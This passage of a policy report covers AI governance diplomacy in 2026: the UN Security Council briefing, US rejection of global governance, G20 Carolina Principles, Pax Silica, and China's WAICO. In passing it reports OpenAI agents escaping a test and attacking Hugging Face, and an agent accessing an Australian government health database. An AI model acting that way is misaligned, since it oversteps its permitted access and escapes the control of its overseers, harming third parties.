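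In the later discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, some participants thought the Geneva session had given developing countries their first real chance to shape AI governance, while others found the talk there abstract. Both judgements seem fair, because the session let many governments hear evidence about safety that they might not have sought out, but gave them nothing to implement.

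### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

On 23 September 2026 France, which held the Council's presidency, convened ministers for a briefing on the most advanced AI models. According to the Center on International Cooperation, this was the first Council meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that such models were a matter for the Council because they spread expertise usable in cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

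The most specific requests came from outside the governments. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and international agreements on safer design. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn each other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems that would let states assess frontier models. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports all three speeches. Together, the proposals cover evidence, testing, warnings and limits, the main tasks a government cannot manage alone.

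Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said dialogue "in this forum and in others" must not drift towards global governance, and quoted Trump's rejection of a "globalist scheme of control of superintelligence" (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). The administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Kratsios said rapid progress was no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures. He told the other governments that Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI for Americans, and that those governments should do the same for their own people, according to News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026).

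Fu Cong criticized exclusive "small circles" in technology and the pressure on countries to pick a side. But he also said more about danger than Chinese speakers had in February or July. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that he called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with risks that arise within AI systems or from their use. He also wanted governments to stop terrorists and criminal gangs from misusing AI and to leave final military decisions to humans.

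Other Council members did not simply side with the United States or China. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, wanted governments to write rules together within the UN. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide for itself how humans keep control over AI, and that international dialogue should be between governments and by consensus, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). Russia was closer to the United States than to France on who should regulate AI.

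### What China wants from the UN

China has asked the UN for much the same things since 2024, which makes its priorities easier to identify than Washington's. It wants capacity-building for developing countries, respect for each state's right to choose its own technology and rules, and decisions made in bodies where every state has an equal say.

China benefits from all of these. Countries that gain computing power and skills may become customers for Chinese models and equipment, particularly if nobody can press them to buy American products. An equal vote favours a government with wide support among developing countries. CSIS argues that Beijing sees UN-based governance as a way to weaken American leadership in AI and gain goodwill, especially while Washington withdraws. That is plausible, but it doesn't make the demands insincere. Developing countries ask for the same help in their own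 statements, and China is one of the few countries able to provide it.

Little of this concerns frontier risk. Chinese envoys repeat at events unrelated to dangerous models that the UN should be the "main channel" for AI governance. Xinhua's *Envoy: China supports UN as main channel for global AI governance* (2026) reported that Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, said this in April 2026 at a session on AI's energy use. The following month, Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, introduced the topic of AI to the Group of Friends on capacity-building by describing its importance for the UN's development goals.

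Fu's September speech to the Council is the best evidence that China's support for the UN might extend to frontier risk, because he raised emergency response and cross-border cooperation, which a dangerous incident would require. But in Xinhua's account he did not ask the UN to run either of them. He linked the UN's role as the main channel to giving developing countries more representation and a stronger voice. China's 2025 action plan made the same distinction. Chinese support for the UN is therefore no sign that Beijing would share test results or accept limits on its developers there.

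Its idea of sovereignty could even hinder cooperation, because a state that insists on choosing its own rules may refuse an inspection or a common threshold as firmly as the United States would.

### The American case and the replies to it

American officials have given several reasons for opposing a UN role in AI, and the reasons are not equally strong.

At the February vote, the American representative first objected on the grounds of the UN's mandate, asking the organisation to concentrate on its core missions, including international peace and security. Seven months later France brought frontier AI to the Security Council as a question of peace and security, and Kratsios warned against global governance there too. Washington's objection must therefore be about more than the General Assembly's authority to deal with AI.

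American officials cite sovereignty more often than any other argument. In October 2025 the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered to the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive" and said that governance must respect national sovereignty. This overstates the threat from the present arrangements, since the panel may not prescribe policy, the Dialogue cannot bind anyone, and the United States can veto any Security Council decision on AI. The fear makes more sense if it is about the future, because a summary of discussion can become a standard that other governments cite against American companies. Kratsios may have meant this by "drift".

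Supporters of a UN role reply that national law is not enough. Spain's representative told the Assembly in February that AI requires frameworks "that no State can build by itself". On the day of the September meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. Australia can regulate the AI sold there, but it could not supervise how a model was trained or tested in America. This is a good argument for cooperation between governments, though not necessarily through the UN. A direct warning from the US government would have met Australia's immediate needs just as well.

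American officials also fear that authoritarian governments will steer international bodies toward their own goals. The banker on the panel and China's skill in building coalitions of developing countries give some support to this concern. But leaving an institution is unlikely to reduce a rival's influence over it. CSIS warned in 2025 that the American withdrawal reinforced a leadership vacuum that China appeared ready to fill.

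The complaint about speed is the hardest to answer. Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* notes that the UN designed many of its procedures in the age of the telegram. Member states agreed on a panel and a dialogue in September 2024 and took 22 months to reach the first session, even though neither body can impose anything. A binding limit would presumably take much longer, and models change greatly in that time. The panel itself has worked faster. It reported within five months and described the Hugging Face attack within about ten weeks, so scientific work can move quickly even when diplomacy is slow.

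These arguments also reflect a disagreement about the danger. A government that considers existential risk an ideological fixation, as Kratsios did in 2025, has little reason to accept constraints on its own industry to reduce that risk. The British foreign secretary answered this view most directly in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He pointed out that the people who build the technology had come to say they could not prevent disaster alone, and said governments could not "outsource to private companies the first duty of government". He also praised Britain's joint testing with the United States, and looked to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 for a single set of global principles. Britain evidently wants more from international bodies than the United States does, but it doesn't expect all of it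 from the UN.

### A narrower refusal than it sounds

Both governments had full access to the UN, and the United States chose to limit its participation. It rejects UN governance of AI, but not the UN as a whole. In the same statement, it called UN control of AI counterproductive and asked member states to keep promoting a secure cyberspace through the First Committee. It thus accepts a UN forum for ransomware and state-sponsored hacking but rejects one for AI, even as AI models become better at both kinds of attack. Choosing a forum subject by subject is close to forum shopping. China also chooses, preferring the UN for the subjects on which it can expect the most votes.

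The Scientific Panel takes frontier risk seriously, especially in its work on agents. Safety is one of the Dialogue's four themes. Scientists and executives have brought proposals to the Security Council, but so far neither the United States nor China has adopted any of them.

The panel's reports give American and Chinese officials a common description of the dangers, and neither government controls the reports. A ministry could use them to check its own assumptions. The UN bodies have not provided a private channel for warnings or a way to compare confidential tests. That September, the two governments agreed directly with each other to talk about AI incidents.

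## American partnerships and the US year as G20 host

The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, but since 2025 it has signed a series of AI agreements with selected governments. Their content is mostly commercial, though at least one also provides for joint work on testing. In 2026 the United States also chaired the G20, which includes China.

### A testing clause in a technology deal

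In September 2025 Trump and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum of understanding on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. According to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI so that they can exchange best practices in metrology, the science of measurement. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in its summary, *A Special Relationship Reboot?*, that the partnership is meant to promote secure AI innovation.

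Three months later, the network of testing institutes used nearly the same word, "re-focus", when it dropped "safety" from its name. The clause in the British deal allows work on dangerous capabilities but contains no commitment to do any.

Most of the deal is about technology and growth. The American and British governments hope to "usher in the next Golden Age of Innovation", according to the preamble to the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the United States was using the deal to export its "tech stack", meaning everything a customer needs to run AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Because the testing clause is part of a larger commercial package, a dispute over tariffs or regulation could also disrupt the testers' work.

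Verdict, a business news site, reported that ministers would convene a working group within six months and hold yearly reviews. It is unclear whether they kept to that timetable. The two institutes kept working together, and in July 2026 they published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. But they were already cooperating before Trump and Starmer signed the deal, so the assessment is weak evidence that it made a difference.

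The United States also signed technology deals with Japan and South Korea that autumn. Both countries already had institutes in the network, so neither needed a new agreement to compare test methods with CAISI. A two-country agreement would be more useful for sharing information that the network's ten members might not trust each other with, such as confidential results on an unreleased model. It is unclear whether either deal has led to such an exchange.

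### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Partnership

The State Department's main AI partnership, Pax Silica, deals with the physical goods that AI depends on. It launched in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined at the second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. Tanner and colleagues list the newcomers as Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Taiwan endorsed the principles through a separate joint statement.

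The partnership has its own Pax Fund, which reuses part of the money Congress set aside for international technology security in the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three projects to be paid for from the fund, worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The plan is for a digital platform that checks the credentials and origin of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals, so that customs officers can clear trusted shipments faster. Panama's ports and customs authorities will try it first, and other Pax Silica countries will follow if the pilot works.

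A platform like this could eventually help with frontier risk. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of advanced chips, so a reliable record of where those chips went would help governments see who could be building such a model. But that isn't the pilot's stated purpose, and China, whose developers the other governments would most want to know about, is outside the partnership.

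At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on an AI Opportunity Partnership. Tanner and colleagues say it aligns the signatories on a "pro-growth approach to AI". They mention no provision on safety or model testing in their summaries of that statement and the Pax Silica declaration, but the summaries are too short to rule one out. Testing does not seem to be a main purpose of either text.

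Partners have not had to choose between Washington and the UN. The EU joined Pax Silica four months after it welcomed the UN's Scientific Panel. Pax Silica also does not meet one of Morse and Keohane's conditions for contested multilateralism, because securing the supply of chips does not conflict with assessing scientific evidence or holding a dialogue in Geneva. It is better understood as a partnership with a different purpose, though it receives the attention and money that Washington withholds from the UN.

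### Selling AI as sovereignty

The American AI Exports Program is the commercial side of the same policy. Kratsios presented its newest parts at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where he also called on governments to reject global governance of AI. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) quotes him as saying that "real AI sovereignty" means "owning and using best-in-class technology" for the benefit of one's people. He advised countries to aim for strategic autonomy and rapid adoption instead of complete self-sufficiency.

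The programme is meant to answer the objection that a country using foreign AI is not very sovereign. Under the National Champions Initiative, the Commerce Department will include a partner country's leading AI companies in the export packages. Customers can keep sensitive data within their own borders. A new branch of the Peace Corps, the American volunteer service, will send technical staff to help governments use AI in public services. Several American agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, will offer financing, and the Treasury is setting up a fund at the World Bank for countries that struggle to adopt AI.

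Despite its hostility to multilateral bodies, the administration will use the World Bank fund to pay for AI adoption. It has chosen a body where votes depend largely on shareholdings and the United States is the largest shareholder.

Kratsios also warned in New Delhi that developing countries were falling behind at a critical moment, much as Chinese diplomats do at the UN. Both governments offer those countries help with computing power and skills, and hope to gain customers. The offers include little on frontier risk, though the White House listed CAISI's standards initiative for AI agents as part of the export effort, arguing that secure standards would give the public confidence in the technology.

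### Coordinating on "real-world harms"

American officials have left some room for cooperation on AI risks. At the start of June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said at the Atlantic Council that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw potential benefits in coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He described these as "real-world harms that are worthy of coordination", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*. He added that the administration had not yet decided how to proceed.

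Read literally, this would allow governments to warn each other of attacks, compare evidence about how criminals use AI, and agree on whom to call. None of that requires a new organisation or a common rule. A shared limit on what developers may release would be harder to fit in, because it would have to apply before any harm occurred. Helberg did not mention biological weapons or loss of control, which he may have regarded as too speculative. Loss of control became harder to dismiss the following month, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face.

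Partners would also need to know which American agency to deal with. The day after Helberg spoke, Trump signed an executive order that lets developers give the federal government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge and gives NIST, CAISI's parent, only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether this early access would feed into CAISI's evaluations, although CAISI had signed its own testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Foreign institutes that have built a working relationship with CAISI may therefore find that other agencies hold the most urgent information.

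### The June suspension

Later in June, the administration temporarily barred foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest models. *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, interprets the export controls as a signal that Washington did not want models capable of powerful cyberattacks to reach its adversaries. The controls also cut off close allies in Europe.

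A reasonable safety argument supported the decision. A government that fears a model's cyber capabilities may want to restrict access until it understands them, and none of the international bodies on AI can impose a binding restriction. But nationality is a crude measure of risk. The controls shut out European hospitals and banks trying to find their own security weaknesses, but not American criminals with accounts.

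The suspension exposed a weakness in the export programme for governments considering it. Kratsios had defined sovereignty as owning and using the best technology, but a customer does not own a closed model that runs on its developer's terms. Washington had now shown that it could withdraw such a model from friendly countries at short notice. The title of a 1 July commentary by Cameron Kerry, who co-wrote the briefing by Tanner and colleagues, describes the "embargo" as scorching the administration's "hopes to export American AI".

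That judgement is too strong if it means that partners ended their partnerships with the United States. Ten more joined Pax Silica at the end of June, and Bloomberg described the restrictions in September as brief. The lasting effect is probably on how buyers think about dependence. UK AISI treats developers' inability to recall open-weight models as a danger. A foreign ministry that has just lost access to an American model may see it as a guarantee of continued access, and the strongest open-weight alternatives are often Chinese.

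A social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV made a similar argument around the start of September, accusing the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI. It singled out Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models, although the company made that decision itself and no lasting American restriction required it. The accusation is self-serving, but the June suspension made it more believable to countries that had done nothing to provoke Washington. The suspension may also make those countries suspicious of the next restriction, even if there is a sound technical reason for it.

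The rules for foreign access to American AI were still unsettled in September, so partners that wanted to plan around it could not yet know the conditions. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reported that the administration was debating a replacement for the Biden-era rule on exporting advanced chips and models.

### A narrower G20

The United States stayed away from the G20 leaders' summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 and did not join its declaration. According to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, the other leaders called for human-centred and "development-oriented" AI and aligned the declaration with UN resolutions and UNESCO's framework on AI ethics. Much of this resembled what China and many developing countries ask for at the UN.

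The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025. The State Department promised to return the G20 to its "core mission of driving economic growth and prosperity", in an announcement quoted in the Global Summitry Project's *Something of a Contradiction*. Washington reduced the working groups to four, covering growth and deregulation, energy, innovation, and trade, down from 22 under Brazil's presidency in 2024, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. It also declined to invite South Africa, a member, over the objections of others.

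Some delegations resented the new agenda. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) quotes two delegates who said that American negotiators had pressed in late June to remove language on poverty reduction, the energy transition and gender from the leaders' declaration. One complained that the Americans treated the summit as "a pretty backdrop for a photo of Trump and Xi". Both spoke anonymously and had a stake in the dispute, but the four working groups are consistent with their account. AI remained prominent because it belonged to the innovation group, where Washington had something it wanted the others to sign.

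### The request that the ministers did not write down

Technology and commerce ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Beforehand, a White House official had said the United States would press G20 members "not to set up new regulatory organizations to oversee AI development". Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that the G20 cannot compel anyone, but that governments cite its language when they act at home. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

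Asking other governments to hold back was awkward for the administration because it had not settled its own approach. Its officials were debating a new AI body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, told the ministers by video that he opposed any new regulator. The White House had also finished, but not published, a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release.

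The meeting produced non-binding guidelines, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026). In them, ministers aim to apply each sector's existing rules where appropriate, and to focus any new regulation on "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address. They also want governments to consider the drawbacks of delayed adoption when they weigh a rule. The agreed text does not call on members to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, although Bloomberg reported that it does. A government that thinks frontier models raise a novel problem could set up a regulator and still follow the principles.

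This flexibility helps explain why every delegation could agree, including those of China and Russia. The EU can keep its AI Act, and China can keep its own rules on AI services. The ministers also called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing for international discussions. Washington and Beijing already appeal to sovereignty at the UN, so both could support this call without conceding anything. The passages on voluntary cooperation and capacity-building also suit China.

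The principles and the longer statement that the G20 ministers issued with them barely address frontier risk, and do not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. The statement covers AI in public services, workers' skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains. Its closest reference to testing for danger is a line encouraging members to "advance measurement science for AI". The ministers also affirm that consumers will decide through competition which models best meet their needs. Relying on consumer choice works tolerably for a product whose faults its buyer will notice, but not for a model whose main victims may be people who never chose to use it.

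At the meeting, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked the governments to set up safety tests for AI systems, according to The Indian Express' *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation*. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission said that governments would need to prepare together for attacks by rogue AI models, but admitted that agreement was hard among so many countries. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, urged governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm. The Hugging Face attack had happened seven weeks earlier, so even Huang's standard would have justified some discussion of agents that escape control.

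The same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system for the G20, warned G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. The Board, an existing body with a narrow remit, was able to raise one part of frontier risk in the G20 while the technology ministers avoided the subject.

### Before Miami

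Negotiators discussed a draft leaders' declaration in Washington at the start of October, according to Kommersant's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026). The foreign ministers met in Atlanta on 30 and 31 October but could not agree on a joint text, so Secretary of State Marco Rubio issued a chair's statement instead. They were divided over the wars in Ukraine and Iran, American tariffs and Chinese actions in the South China Sea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *G-20 foreign ministers end Atlanta meeting without consensus on key issues* (2026). News' *G20 foreign ministers conclude Atlanta meeting with focus on energy security* (2026) mainly covers energy, supply chains, shipping routes and food, and has nothing on AI governance.

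Even close partners resisted Washington's vocabulary. After a separate meeting in Atlanta, the United States, Australia, India and Japan issued a joint statement that referred six times to the importance of "Super Intelligence" for growth. Each time, an asterisk led to a footnote explaining that the term meant artificial intelligence in Australia, India and Japan. The footnote is useful because researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, and a warning about such a system should not be mistaken for a remark about chatbots.

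Trump repeated the American position at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, saying "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to ABP Live's *APEC Summit*. G20 leaders are due to meet at his golf club in Doral, near Miami, on 14 and 15 December. Washington wants them to formally adopt the Carolina Principles there, which should be one of the easier items because ministers have already agreed the wording. If disputes over Ukraine or South Africa prevent a joint declaration, the principles may remain a ministers' text, but this would make little practical difference because they are not binding either way.

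### Choosing partners and setting agendas

Only the United States had a free choice in these arrangements. It founded Pax Silica without China and decided which governments to offer technology deals. Both countries have seats in the G20, where American conduct resembles an unusual kind of forum shopping. The administration boycotted the G20 during South Africa's presidency, then used it within a year of taking over the presidency. The members were largely the same, but the United States now controlled the invitations and the agenda.

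The clause on CAISI and UK AISI is the most useful part of these agreements for frontier risk because it supports people who already test dangerous capabilities. Partners could use Helberg's list of real-world harms to warn one another if the administration decides to act on it. The restriction on Anthropic's models was the only measure with legal force, and the United States imposed it alone.

American and Chinese officials did meet in Chapel Hill. Kratsios described his meeting with Yin Hejun, China's science and technology minister, as "great". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had discussed how they could work together, but he saw no reason to ease the restrictions on chip exports. Neither Kratsios nor Lutnick announced a shared test result, a warning procedure or a limit on models. The G20 gave the two sides a text they could both sign and an occasion to talk, three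 weeks before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington.

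## China's World AI Cooperation Organization and its year as APEC host

China also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which brings it together with mostly developing countries. In 2026 it hosted and chaired APEC, a group of 21 Pacific Rim economies that includes the United States. WAICO is harder than APEC to reconcile with Chinese doctrine, because Beijing calls the UN the main channel for AI governance and opposes exclusive groupings.

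### From a speech to a signed agreement

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, he warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an emerging AI "monopoly". Xi Jinping promoted the proposal at the APEC summit in South Korea that autumn. Tanner and colleagues note that the United States skipped the leaders' meeting, which made it easier for Xi to present China as the champion of multilateral cooperation. Vladimir Putin backed the proposal in talks with Xi in February 2026 (Interfax, 2026).

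Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's World AI Conference opened. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to CCTV (2026). Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reported that the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November.

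Countries then had to approve the agreement at home. China's legislature did so on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify. Later that month, Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, signed a decree accepting the agreement. Vesti (2026), a Russian state news service, reported that the decree required Russian diplomats to notify China, which keeps the official record of who has joined.

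The date the agreement takes effect is less certain. Klerk.ru (2026), a Russian business site, gives 26 November as the date for both the agreement and the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two. On 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry was still describing WAICO as in preparation and promising to get it running.

### What the founding agreement provides

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* summarises the WAICO agreement. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also create working groups and other subsidiary bodies. Any state may join, and the Council can admit any outside government or intergovernmental organisation as an observer. WAICO's headquarters is in Shanghai, and a sister body, the World Data Organization, is in Beijing. When SESEC published its summary, WAICO had not settled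 its leadership.

The summary gives no voting rule, budget or number of ratifications needed, details that would help show how much control China keeps. A host that pays most of an organisation's bills can steer its work even when every member has one vote. Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), wrote in August that little was known about how WAICO would operate or who would fund it.

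WAICO's purpose is clearer. SESEC lists three priorities:

- building AI capacity through training, joint research and exchanges on policy, so that developing countries gain access to the technology
- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encouraging shared open-source development
- supporting the UN, including by carrying out the Global Digital Compact

The matching service makes WAICO partly a trade promotion body. Members other than China also hope to sell through it. Russian Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said taking part would help promote Russian AI abroad, according to Interfax.

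WAICO's main functions also include harmonising technical standards and making AI systems work together, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states. Kazakhstan's government said the organisation would develop common approaches to governance and safe development for civilian purposes only (Zakon.kz (2026)).

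### Who joined and who stayed out

The table follows SESEC's list of the first 37 signatories, which places Russia in Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
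| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

A Chinese government-linked centre estimated that these countries cover nearly half the world's territory and population, although China accounts for a large part of that population. None of them belongs to the G7, the OECD or the EU. India, Singapore, Egypt and Saudi Arabia are not on the list either, although India belongs to the BRICS group of emerging economies with China, Russia and Brazil.

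Some governments wanted good relations with China on AI but did not sign at first. Thailand, for example, is not among the 37 signatories. Its prime minister nevertheless spoke at the opening of the conference, praised China's role in the technology and offered to cooperate, according to Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

Other governments joined both Chinese and American projects. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica three weeks before it signed the WAICO agreement. Kenya is a founding member of both WAICO and the network of AI testing institutes. Brazil takes part in the OECD's AI partnership. These countries evidently do not see WAICO as an alliance that rules out working with the United States, and neither power has made them choose.

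### How WAICO fits with the UN as main channel

China presents WAICO as a support for the UN. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and the third of WAICO's priorities is to help the UN play a better role. A commentary from the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) had called the proposed body "complementary, not contradictory". Russia's foreign ministry similarly said that WAICO should treat the UN as the central place for global discussion of AI and assist the negotiations there, according to Rambler (2026).

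Guterres gave this answer some support. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of the governance initiative that Xi announced in 2023. In his speech, he also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. His praise makes it harder to portray WAICO as an attack on the UN. But he was speaking for himself, and the member states have not given WAICO any role in UN work.

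WAICO's first priority is to help developing countries close the digital divide, but China's own 2025 action plan called the UN the main channel for that work. The UN is also trying to do more of it. At the Global Dialogue in Geneva, Guterres promoted a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. He said more than 20 governments had nominated centres for a UN-supported training network.

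In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues), Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, considers two readings of WAICO. The first is that it is a parallel institution meant to set standards and make countries dependent on China before the UN produces anything binding. The second is that its training and computing programmes match the proposed UN fund so closely that governments could combine them. Graylin thinks the first reading is right about China's intentions and the second is right about WAICO's content. He recommends that Western governments seek observer status and take part in technical work on evaluation.

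China could pay into the fund or let WAICO and the UN run training together to show that it means to help the UN. If it puts its money into WAICO alone, developing countries will still get help, but the UN will have fewer resources for the task Beijing gave it.

WAICO also fits poorly with China's opposition to exclusive groupings. 吳 reports in *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理* that Wang Yi told Pakistan's foreign minister China had worked with "like-minded" countries to set it up, the same phrase Washington uses for its own partners. The similarity is limited, because any state may join WAICO, whereas the United States decides who can join Pax Silica.

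### Rival institution or empty container

Critics of WAICO disagree about whether it is dangerous or merely vague. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which defends free expression, calls it part of a Chinese strategy of building parallel institutions. He argues in the CEIAS collection that WAICO could matter without replacing any existing body. By training officials, coordinating research and setting standards, it could make Chinese approaches seem normal, and its members could then promote them in more influential forums. He worries especially about China's idea of cyber sovereignty, which in practice means accepting a state's control of information.

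Blablová thinks commentators pay too much attention to norms, which are only one part of WAICO's work. She describes the organisation as mostly an "institutionalized container" for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. WAICO's vagueness fits a pattern in recent Chinese initiatives. In her view, the main benefits to China may be more partners, lasting support for its positions at the UN, and new ways to sell Chinese AI.

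Xi's offers at the conference are consistent with this view. He promised 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries, cooperation centres with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the African Union, and an AI-based weather warning system. About 1,000 training places a year for the whole developing world could matter to a small country with few specialists, but it is a modest start for an organisation that Xi called "an important milestone in the history of AI development".

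Caster and Blablová disagree less than they first appear to. Both expect WAICO to gain influence more through practical work than through formal rules, and Caster calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" for now. The strongest evidence for Caster's concern would be a WAICO standard that conflicts with one from ISO, IEC or the ITU. Such a standard would make WAICO a rival in Morse and Keohane's sense, which training courses alone do not.

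### Open models and the limits of WAICO's safety work

WAICO's texts mention safety, but mostly in general terms. The agreement's stated aim is AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua, and SESEC's summary also lists reducing risks and promoting trustworthy AI. Neither account mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or limits on releasing models. In 2025 CGTN described a more ambitious plan that included a "rapid response unit", which might have helped in an emergency. SESEC's summary does not mention one, though the Council could create it later.

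Safety is one of many subjects in the other documents from the 2026 conference. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) lists two main documents, which are action plans on AI cooperation and development and on the ethical governance of AI. Tanner and colleagues report that the cooperation plan covers eight areas, including security governance, computing power and open ecosystems. Chinese ministries also published a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries.

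Xi spoke more directly about danger. Paul Triolo, who attended the conference, says the speech was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI and keeping it safe and secure. A leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". But Xi's remarks do not commit WAICO to any particular work, and Chinese officials may have other priorities.

People close to the regulators told Graylin in Shanghai that safety in practice meant security and control of information. Loss of control over AI was largely absent from AI companies' priorities, although some Chinese safety institutions were paying more attention to it. He concluded that foreign governments would make more progress by proposing joint work against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI in cyber, biological and chemical attacks. These are one visitor's impressions from unnamed sources, but they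 are consistent with the emphasis on content in CAICT's testing platform.

Several Chinese participants told Graylin that American chip controls made safety worse because companies short of computing power would cut back on testing. This could well be true of some companies, but it is also a convenient argument for people who want more chips, and extra computing power would not by itself make a company spend any of it on safety.

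Open-weight models are central to what China offers WAICO's members. According to Alicia García Herrero, an economist who contributed to the CEIAS collection, Beijing hopes to make these models the global default, especially in countries where cost matters more than small differences in benchmark scores. Foreign suppliers cannot switch these models off, which has mattered more to buyers since Washington suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models in June.

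The same openness makes members responsible for safety. A ministry in Zambia or Laos that runs a Chinese model on its own computers would need to know how easily someone could hijack it or remove its safeguards. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 found large differences in how easily Chinese models can be hijacked, so members would benefit from advice on which model to use and how to protect it. Blablová suggests that WAICO could make AI safer worldwide if it encouraged stricter testing of the models its members adopt. This would fit its capacity-building work without requiring members to agree on a limit for developers.

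Beijing may also become less willing to share its best models. Graylin cites July reports from Reuters and the Financial Times that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models, though the heads of Chinese AI companies told him they had felt no pressure to stop publishing weights. If China restricted its most capable models, it could keep some dangerous capabilities from the public, but WAICO's members would find that Chinese technology also came with political conditions.

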